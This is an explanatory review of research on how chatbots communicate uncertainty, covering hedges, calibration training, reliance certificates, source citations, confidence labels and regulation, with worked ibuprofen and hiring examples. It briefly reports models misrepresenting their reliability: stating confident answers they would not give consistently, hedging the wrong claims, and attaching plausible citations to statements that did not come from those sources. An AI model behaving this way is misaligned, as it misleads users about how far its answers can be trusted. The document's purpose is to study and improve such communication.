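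A number can give the impression that someone has measured a model's accuracy when no one has. If a chatbot's stated confidence hasn't been tested on questions about drug interactions, "87% sure" is less honest than a plain description of what the answer depends on. If it has been tested, the best form combines a verbal estimate, a number and the kind of question the number covers, such as "This is very likely right. About 19 in 20 of my answers to questions like this are correct."

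### Hedges that carry no information

A hedge is useful if it appears with a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. Suppose that 800 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers are right, and that it writes "I'm not sure" with 10% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. Then 80 of the 200 hedged answers are right, as are 720 of the 800 unhedged ones. A user should therefore be 40% confident in an answer with the hedge and 90% confident in one without it.

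If a chatbot ends every answer with "I can make mistakes, so consult a professional," the warning may remind a new user that the chatbot can be wrong, but it won't help her tell which answers to doubt. If she sees the same line after advice about both sunscreen and kidney failure, she may also learn to skip it.

Pinhanez wants AI systems to show their uncertainty in easily understood forms, but also to make users distrust the results "in a systematic and deliberate way" and to avoid explanations that increase confidence. His first recommendation is sound, and later studies have supported his suspicion that explanations make people too confident. But systematic distrust, much like a blanket warning, would lower confidence in right and wrong answers alike. It made more sense in 2021, when one of his examples was a model that said a blade of grass has one eye.

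The wording of a hedge also matters. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of an imaginary AI search engine. When its answers began with first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with them less often and answered more questions correctly, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had similar but weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

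First-person hedges may work better because they make clear that the doubt concerns this answer, whereas "It's not clear" can also mean that experts disagree. But a first-person hedge may also lead people to imagine a speaker examining its own mind. "This answer may be wrong" would avoid that, although Kim and colleagues' experiment doesn't show whether it would work as well.

Models often hedge in the wrong places. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) compared how decisively models worded their answers with how consistently they gave them. The models usually wrote decisively even when their answers varied from run to run, and when instructed to express uncertainty, they added hedges that matched that variation poorly. Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest how much readers would gain if the wording did match.

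### Different kinds of uncertainty

"I'm not sure" also leaves out why, and the reason determines what the reader should do next.

| Source of the uncertainty | Example | More useful wording |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The chatbot doesn't know how well the woman's kidneys work | "This depends on your kidney function, which a blood test can measure." |
| Conflicting sources | Two studies of a drug reach different conclusions | "The larger study found no added risk, but a study of older patients did." |
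| An ambiguous question | She may mean ibuprofen tablets or the gel | "This answer is about tablets. Much less of the gel reaches the blood." |
| Disputed values | She asks whether she may break a promise to her mother | "People who agree on the facts disagree about how far such a promise binds you." |

Models are most likely to guess, rather than express uncertainty, when they lack knowledge. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on things that do not exist, such as invented technical terms, because any description of them must be false. Models treated these terms much as they treated real but rare ones. This matters in medicine and law, where rare terms are common and users often lack the expertise to notice a made-up answer. A model may also need to distinguish between facts it lacks, facts that only the user has, and facts that nobody knows. Users can look up the first and supply the second,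 but can only allow for the third.

A confidence figure can't reveal that a question was ambiguous. Pinhanez describes asking Google for the size of the world economy in 2021. It gave about $85 trillion in English but $226 trillion in Portuguese, because it had matched the Portuguese question to total wealth instead of annual output. Both figures may have been accurate, but a few words stating which quantity each one measured would have revealed the mix-up.

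Suppose a user asks whether to move her mother, and the answer depends on how much a promise matters. The model should explain what each view of the promise implies for her case and let her weigh them. Saying "I'm 70% sure it would be wrong to move your mother" would suggest that more evidence could raise the figure to 100%, when the disagreement is about values.

### Explaining a conflict between sources

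Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, built a system called CLUE that explains uncertainty caused by conflicting evidence. It takes a claim and two pieces of evidence, and works in three steps:

1. It measures the model's uncertainty from the probabilities of three verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or does neither.
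2. It finds pairs of phrases that influenced the verdict, using the model's internal attention scores, and has another model label each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
3. It has the first model explain its uncertainty using the three most important pairs.

The measure of uncertainty is called entropy, and it rises as the probability spreads more evenly over the verdicts:

entropy = −(sum over verdicts of probability × log of probability)

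Probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% give an entropy of about 0.39, and 40%, 40% and 20% give about 1.05. The highest possible value is about 1.10, when all three verdicts are equally likely. But entropy can't distinguish conflicting evidence from sparse evidence, so the explanation is needed.

To test faithfulness, the researchers inserted random words into the input and checked whether the explanations mentioned the words that had changed the model's uncertainty most. With an ordinary prompt, the explanations mentioned influential words slightly less often than other words, with correlations between −0.03 and −0.13. With CLUE, the correlations rose to between about 0.01 and 0.10, so even the best explanations were only weakly related to what had changed the model's uncertainty.

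Twelve people then ranked explanations of 40 claims. For each claim, they saw one explanation from an ordinary prompt and one from each of two versions of CLUE. They ranked a CLUE explanation first for helpfulness 73% of the time, and the ordinary prompt's explanation first 28% of the time. For overall quality, the figures were 68% and 33%.

These results are only weak evidence that CLUE's explanations are better. The CLUE figures seem to combine both versions, and if people had ranked the three explanations at random, a CLUE version would have come first about 67% of the time. The overall quality result is therefore almost exactly what chance would produce, and the advantage in helpfulness is small. The raters' agreement was also only moderate or poor. They judged how good the explanations seemed, and the study didn't test whether the explanations helped anyone make better decisions.

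The idea still deserves further tests, because a reader can act on a named conflict. If two leaflets give conflicting advice about whether ibuprofen is safe with lisinopril, she can check which is newer or which one covers people who take diuretics. She wouldn't know what to check if the answer came only with "73% confident". Sun and colleagues note that CLUE covers only conflicts within the evidence, not gaps in the model's knowledge or conflicts between the evidence and what the model has learned.

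### Training a model to report its confidence

Kalai and colleagues' penalty teaches a model when to stay silent. Another approach is to let it answer every question but reward it for stating an accurate confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* with a method called RLCR. The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, and then states a confidence, q, between 0 and 1. Its reward is:

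reward = C − (q − C)²

C is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 scores 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a wrong answer with the same confidence scores −0.81.

If the model's answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.36, stating 0.9 gives 0.27, and claiming certainty gives 0.20. Stating the true probability, p, always gives the highest average reward, which is p². The model therefore also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Without the first term in the formula, it could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

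The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, on questions that required combining facts from several passages. Its expected calibration error was 0.37 after ordinary training, which rewarded only right answers, and 0.03 after RLCR, with almost the same accuracy. On mathematics, the error was 0.26 after ordinary training and 0.10 after RLCR. Ordinary training made calibration worse on unfamiliar kinds of question, while RLCR improved it.

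This is good evidence that the reward causes much of the problem, because the researchers changed the reward and compared the results. Xing's objection does not apply to this method, since a model trained this way never has to refuse. But the method only works with questions whose answers a program can check, which excludes most moral questions and much medical advice. Calibration was also better on the training subjects than on unfamiliar ones, where the model could still be confident in two contradictory answers.

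### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) found that people's trust in official statistics and news fell only slightly when they were told a figure was uncertain. Developers might have a similar worry, that users will stop trusting a model that admits doubt. The paper reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Some people saw a figure alone, and others saw it with a numerical range or a verbal statement that it was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty in both forms, but the small loss of trust in the figures and their source came mostly from the verbal statements, while numerical ranges caused little or none.

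Those sources were institutions with established reputations, so the results may not carry over to chatbots. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, first-person hedges did lower people's confidence in the AI system. But people also answered more questions correctly, so part of the lost confidence was misplaced.

Moderate hedging may even increase trust. In *Confronting verbalized uncertainty* (Xu, Song and Lee, 2025), 156 people played a word-guessing game with advice from a language model. Those whose model expressed moderate uncertainty trusted it more, were more satisfied and performed better than those whose model expressed high or low uncertainty. This evidence is only suggestive, because the game had low stakes and the groups were small.

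Together, the studies suggest that just telling people "this is uncertain" reduces their trust more than giving a specific range, and gives them less information. A company might still lose customers to a rival whose chatbot always sounded sure, which would give the company, but not its customers, a reason to want uncertainty hidden.

### Rewriting the ibuprofen answer

The original reply to the woman contained the hedges "usually" and "otherwise healthy", but they don't tell her what could make her an exception.

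The evidence allows a more specific answer. Lapi, Azoulay and colleagues (2013) studied nearly half a million British patients on blood pressure drugs in *Concurrent use of diuretics, angiotensin converting enzyme inhibitors, and angiotensin receptor blockers with non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs and risk of acute kidney injury*. Adding a painkiller like ibuprofen to a drug like lisinopril did not measurably raise the rate of sudden kidney injury. When patients were also taking a diuretic, adding the painkiller raised the rate by 31% overall and by 82% in the first 30 days. The original claim that the risk comes "mainly with longer use" is therefore false reassurance for someone whose tablets contain a diuretic.

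A better reply would name the fact that could reverse the advice and tell her how to check it. It would separate what the chatbot doesn't know about her from what researchers don't know, and it would leave out a percentage unless someone had tested the chatbot's figures on similar questions. It could read:

> If your tablets contain only lisinopril and your kidneys are healthy, a few days of low-dose ibuprofen tablets is usually acceptable. It's important to check the box first for a diuretic, such as hydrochlorothiazide. If it lists one, or if you take a separate "water tablet", it's important to speak to a pharmacist before taking any ibuprofen. The three drugs together can injure the kidneys, and the risk appears highest in the first month, so a short course isn't necessarily safe. The same advice applies if you have kidney disease or heart failure, or if you are dehydrated. Neither I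 nor your sister can tell how well your kidneys work, but a recent blood test would show it. A large study found no clear increase in kidney injuries when people took ibuprofen-type painkillers with lisinopril-type drugs and no diuretic, though it could have missed a small increase.

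## What else should a user be shown before relying on an answer?

The rewritten ibuprofen reply could name the fact that would reverse the advice because researchers had counted kidney injuries among people taking the same drugs. For much of the advice people want from chatbots, no such data exists. Suppose a bakery owner asks which of two applicants she should hire as manager. A year later she will know how the person she hired turned out, but not how the other would have done. If the chatbot said it was "80% sure", the figure would mean little, because nobody can check how often it was right across a large set of similar answers.

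In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) propose testing how far a recommendation holds when the question changes. They use "warrant" to mean the range of circumstances in which a recommendation has support, which is narrower than most philosophers' use of the word. Their "reliance certificate" records the results of four groups of tests, which a program can run.

### Four tests of a recommendation

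Say the owner's question is whether to hire Amira, who has baked for ten years but never managed anyone, or Ben, who has run a café for three years. The chatbot recommends Ben. The program then does the following:

1. **Repeat the question.** It asks exactly the same thing ten more times, each in a new conversation.
2. **Reword it.** It lists Ben first, asks which applicant would be the worse choice, combines those two changes, and swaps a word for a close synonym. The decision is still the same, so the recommendation should be too.
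3. **Make the case more specific.** It tries eight narrower versions of the job, such as a manager who will also do half the baking.
4. **Extend it.** It tries eight broader or related jobs, such as the manager of any food shop.

The level of warrant depends on the earliest group in which the recommendation changes.

| Where the recommendation first changes | Warrant | What the owner should do |
|---|---|---|
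| Repeating or rewording | None | Find some other basis for choosing |
| More specific cases | Conditional | Work out which specific case is hers |
| Related cases | Basic | Use the advice for this job but not for others |
| Nowhere | Strong | Rely on it more widely |

Suppose the chatbot recommends Ben every time the question is repeated or reworded, but recommends Amira if the manager will do half the baking. The recommendation has conditional warrant. The owner now knows that it depends on how much baking the manager will do, which the chatbot never asked her and which she can decide. The same test could have helped the woman with the sore back. If the program had also run her question with lisinopril tablets that contained a diuretic, and the answer had changed, she would have known to check the packaging for one.

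One reversal is enough to fail a group, which makes the certificate sensitive to chance. A model that picks Ben 95% of the time will pass ten repetitions only about 60% of the time. Vardi and Sedoc consider some of these reversals informative, since a model may reasonably alternate between two applicants who are almost equally good. The certificate also records the number of reversals, so the owner could see whether the chatbot chose Amira once in ten attempts or five times.

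The whole procedure takes about 31 questions per recommendation and needs a second model to write the variations. That is little extra work for a hiring decision but a lot to add to every reply.

### A belief that could not easily have been false

The certificate draws on an idea from epistemology, held by philosophers such as Ernest Sosa and Timothy Williamson, that knowledge has to be "safe", meaning that the belief could not easily have been false. If a man reads the time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago, his belief is true but not safe, because he would have believed the same thing five minutes later, when it was false. Keith DeRose treats this as a matter of degree, so the further circumstances could change with the belief still matching the truth, the stronger the believer's position.

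However, the program checks only whether a recommendation stays the same, not whether it is right. A model that always gave the same answer would pass any test of consistency, even if the answer were wrong. This is the main objection to the certificate, and Vardi and Sedoc accept that a "stubborn" model could earn strong warrant for everything it recommends. They suggest that organisations first try models on many different decisions and look out for any model that gives nearly all of them the same level.

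That precaution would not catch a prejudice that affects only some decisions. If a model is biased toward men as managers, it may choose Ben in all 31 runs. The published instructions for writing variations leave the two options unchanged apart from their order, so no test would swap the applicants' names while keeping their experience the same. An employer could add that test only if she had thought of the problem.

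The certificate can also miss a condition that matters if none of the eight narrower cases includes it. Running too few tests can make the warrant look stronger than it is, but never weaker.

### How well does the certificate work?

Vardi and Sedoc tested the certificate on ten sets of four questions, with one question per set for each level of warrant. Experts wrote half of the sets and reviewed the other half, and the levels were fixed before any model was given the questions. For all six models, the average level on the certificate never fell as the preset level increased. The upward trend was statistically clear for five of them. The exception was GPT-4.1 nano, a small model whose answers changed so easily that 36 of the 40 got no warrant.

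The certificate was less accurate at assigning levels to individual questions. It matched the preset level exactly for 60% of questions with GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the six models, and for 30% with GPT-4.1 nano.

These questions also provide the best evidence on consistent errors. Experts had named the better option for 30 of them, and whenever a model's certificate showed any warrant, the model had picked that option. So none of the stable recommendations on those 30 questions was wrong by the experts' standard. But models probably also do well on questions where experts can agree on an answer, and consistent errors seem more likely on contested or unfamiliar subjects.

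The other evidence comes from 100 questions whose answers can't easily be checked, on topics from real chatbot conversations. Sixty-three people chose between the options, with about 21 answering each question. If a recommendation holds across many versions of a case, people who imagine the case differently should still tend to agree about it. Warrant and agreement were in fact positively correlated for all seven models tested, and clearly so for six, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.59.

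Agreement doesn't prove that an answer is correct, though. People split 12 to 10 on whether an electric car or a train is more energy efficient per person, while two Claude models had strong warrant for their answers. The models may know more about trains. On other questions, models and people may share a prejudice, which would make a wrong recommendation look well supported by both measures.

The certificate gives a user information that a model's stated confidence does not. Two models said they were 100% confident about whether it is better for a musician to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, but they changed their answers when the program repeated or reworded the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 45% confident about whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, but its answer did not change in any test. Over all 100 questions, warrant and confidence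 together predicted human agreement better than confidence alone, although for two models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, the improvement could have been due to chance.

Rewording the question contributed most to these results, and extending it to related cases added little. A user can therefore get part of the benefit by rewording the question themselves. The bakery owner could open a new conversation, list the applicants in the opposite order and ask which would be the worse choice. Nobody has yet tested whether people who see a certificate make better decisions.

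### Making the user think first

A certificate gives the user more information, while other measures control when she sees the answer, so that she has to think before she can copy it. Psychologists call these measures cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions in an experiment with 199 people: participants made their own decision first, waited for the AI's suggestion, or had to ask for it. Overreliance was lower than with ordinary explanations. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the benefit was greater for those who enjoy effortful thinking.

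Forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study in which 373 people used AI recommendations to judge psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing measures failed to reduce the bias those recommendations caused, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. If that pattern is general, the people who most need help would benefit least from forcing. *AI Watchdog* also notes that the favourable results come from single decisions, but a chatbot conversation may contain dozens. Few people would put up with a delay before each reply.

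Fernandes and colleagues also recommend asking users for their own reasoning first. That makes sense for the bakery owner, who has met both applicants and knows things about them that she never typed. It makes less sense for the woman with the sore back, who has no independent view of drug interactions and would probably repeat her sister's answer if the chatbot made her commit to one.

### Sources

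A link to a source requires less of the user and lets her check the answer against something other than the model. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people each answered eight yes-or-no factual questions with help from an AI that was wrong half the time. The AI's answers came with an explanation, three links, both, or neither. The links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages.

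| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Average time when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 53 seconds |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 63 seconds |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 83 seconds |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 86 seconds |

The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, which is why the wrong answers were so believable. Explanations raised agreement with right and wrong answers alike. Sources on their own raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as a useful aid should, but added about half a minute. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the protection against wrong answers.

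Even with sources alone, people accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers, probably mainly because 189 of the 308 people never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people reached the right answer 37% of the time if they opened a link and 24% if they didn't. Those who clicked may have been more careful anyway, so the links may explain only part of the difference.

Most people surveyed about chatbots say they check the answers, but participants in a study that recorded checking rarely did. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users, and about 95% said they verified answers at least some of the time. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 frequent users, mostly students, and 67% said they double-checked information before acting on it. Those who trusted chatbots more were no less likely to say so. *Citations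 and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) recorded what people did, and participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers, although resting the mouse on a citation was enough to show its web address. People may check more when a decision depends on the answer, which was not the case in this study.

### Citations that support the claim poorly

A citation can affect belief even if nobody opens it. In an experiment by Ding and colleagues, 303 participants asked ChatGPT their own questions and rated their trust in each answer. The answers had zero, one or five citations, and for some participants the researchers replaced the real citations with random ones taken from other people's questions. Citations raised trust, but five raised it no more than one did. Random citations also raised trust, although less than relevant ones.

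Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 Americans answers from Google's AI search on subjects such as gun control and vaccination. Links raised trust as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid. Perhaps the random citations in the smaller experiment were easier to spot because readers could see from the web address that the subject was wrong.

*Search Arena* (2025) found much the same thing when users chose between two answers from chatbots that could search the web. Each claim with a supporting citation made users more likely to prefer an answer, with a statistical weight of 0.29. The weight for claims with irrelevant citations was 0.27. If developers train models on preferences like these, the training will reward irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones.

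A citation may support a claim without being where the claim came from. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that a model can generate a statement from what it learned in training and then attach a plausible source. This matters little to the woman with the sore back, because she can read the cited page to check whether it says ibuprofen is safe with her tablets.

A user is more likely to read a source if the relevant passage is already on her screen. The eight people whom Warren and colleagues interviewed tended to prefer excerpts that opened within the conversation, and one said she wouldn't check a link if she was in a rush. Irons and colleagues' fact-checkers saved time, without losing accuracy, when they got three retrieved paragraphs instead of a full article. Current products often make checking harder than it needs to be. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References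 in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) examined 1,517 references in nine chatbots and concluded that many designs reduce them to "static decorations".

### Warnings, labels and disagreement

A product can also do some of the checking and show the user the results. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, showed 21 crowd workers pairs of answers in which one was based on better material. The workers said which answer they trusted more, then chose again after reading truthful notes about both. They might read, for example, that an answer had no traceable source, or that it covered only one aspect of the subject and might miss others, which the note listed. The workers picked the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without the notes and in 165 with them.

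That is a large improvement, and a note about missing topics is very close to what the ibuprofen reply lacked. But the researchers had deliberately weakened the worse answers, so they knew what the notes should say. A real product would have to detect the flaws itself, and might miss the same things the model did. Six of the 21 workers also provided 180 of the 300 comparisons. Even with such plain warnings, the workers failed to choose the better answer almost half the time, often because the other one seemed clearer or more practical.

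Short labels can do harm if they are wrong. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a chatbot's reply about plant care, physics or medicine. Half of the replies were wrong, including one that gave a starting dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug, that was five times too high. The researchers marked many of the replies as high or low confidence, regardless of whether they were right. These labels affected people's ratings as much as correctness did. On a five-point scale, people rated right answers 0.15 points more accurate than wrong ones, and answers marked "high confidence" 0.15 points more accurate than those marked "low".

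The interviews suggest that users may misread even an accurate confidence label. Some people took "85% confident" to mean an 85% chance that the answer was right. Others thought it meant that 85% of the answer was right, or that 85% of it came from its source. One person took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't have to.

Showing disagreement between several answers avoids that problem, since the user can see that they conflict. In *One vs. Many* (2024), Lee and colleagues had 252 people read one, two or three AI-written passages on the same question. When the passages were inconsistent, readers thought the AI was less capable but understood the information better, and the benefit was greatest with two passages. Contradictions within a single answer can also help. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, people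 agreed with wrong answers 83% of the time when the explanation was consistent and 70% of the time when it contradicted itself. However, the researchers hadn't assigned the contradictions at random, and only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained one.

Extra answers take time to read, so it might be best to show the bakery owner only two, each to a slightly different version of her question. One would recommend Ben and the other Amira, and a line would explain that the job in the second version includes baking.

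### What users ask for and cannot specify

Some people try to get this kind of information by writing standing instructions for their chatbot. In *Epistemic Alignment*, Clark, Shen and colleagues (2025) compared 128 examples from Reddit with a list of ten problems in conveying knowledge. The list includes when a model should decline to answer, how much it should hedge, how many viewpoints it should include, whether its citations are reliable and how it can avoid flattering the user. About 92% of the instructions dealt with at least one of the ten problems, and 80% with more than one. These percentages are weak evidence of what the public wants, because people who post their instructions on Reddit are unusually keen users and ten such broad problems would cover most instructions.

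One user told the chatbot to challenge him if it found fault with what he said. Others told it to skip disclaimers about its expertise, or to act as the most qualified expert in a subject. One invented a scale for the length of replies, from V=1 for brief to V=3 for in-depth. People had shared these instructions because they trusted whoever wrote them, but they had no measurements of whether the instructions worked.

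A request to "cite reputable sources" leaves the model to decide what counts as reputable. Clark and colleagues found that, as of early 2025, neither ChatGPT nor Claude had separate controls for standards of evidence, the expression of uncertainty or the balance of viewpoints. Users also could not confirm that a reply had followed their preferences. Someone who asks for "appropriate uncertainty" can see whether the reply hedges more, but not whether it hedges the doubtful claims. Yona and colleagues found that models given such instructions often hedged the wrong claims.

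The paper proposes settings that persist across conversations, along with marks in each reply to show where a setting had an effect. These would make preferences easier to state but would not make an answer better supported. A user who turned the hedges off might get a more satisfying reply and a less accurate idea of how far to trust it.

### What standards, laws and company rules require

Some published rules for developers require a system's answers, or its confidence in them, to have enough support. Others require only that the developer disclose certain facts, which it can do even when the support for an answer is weak.

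The clearest rule about when a system should answer is "knowledge limits", one of four principles of explainable AI that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2021. A system that follows it operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output. In NIST's example, a program that identifies birds should decline to name a species if the picture shows an apple or if the bird is too blurred. The principle is voluntary and sets no threshold for confidence. It is also harder to apply to a chatbot, which its makers designed to answer questions about almost anything.

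The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has binding rules for "high-risk" uses, which include hiring and lending. Article 13 requires the provider of such a system to supply instructions for use. These must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, what could affect that accuracy, and what people need to know to interpret the output. This information bears on warrant. If the bakery owner had bought a system made for choosing between applicants, she would learn how accurate its provider had found it to be, but not how well supported its choice of Ben was. Amira would not receive the instructions.

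Article 86 lets someone seriously affected by a high-risk system's output ask whoever used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of its role and the main elements of the decision. The owner could comply by telling Amira that the system had ranked her lower because she had never managed anyone. That could help her contest the decision, but it would not establish that management experience was a good reason to prefer Ben. Neither article would normally cover a private question to a general chatbot about ibuprofen.

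OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules for how their models should behave, including that the confidence a model expresses should be justified. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which Clark and colleagues examined, told models to "express uncertainty or qualify the answers appropriately" and not to change their position just to agree with the user. Anthropic's documents at that time said less about hedging, but its January 2026 constitution for Claude says that Claude should base its confidence on the evidence and reasoning, and should not convey more or less confidence than it has.

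These rules describe what the companies are aiming for, but the guessing rates Artificial Analysis measured show that their models often fall short. The woman reading about ibuprofen can't tell from the published rule whether the reply she got follows it. She would be better served by a table of how often the chatbot is right about medicines at each level of confidence it expresses, but none of these texts requires a company to give her one.
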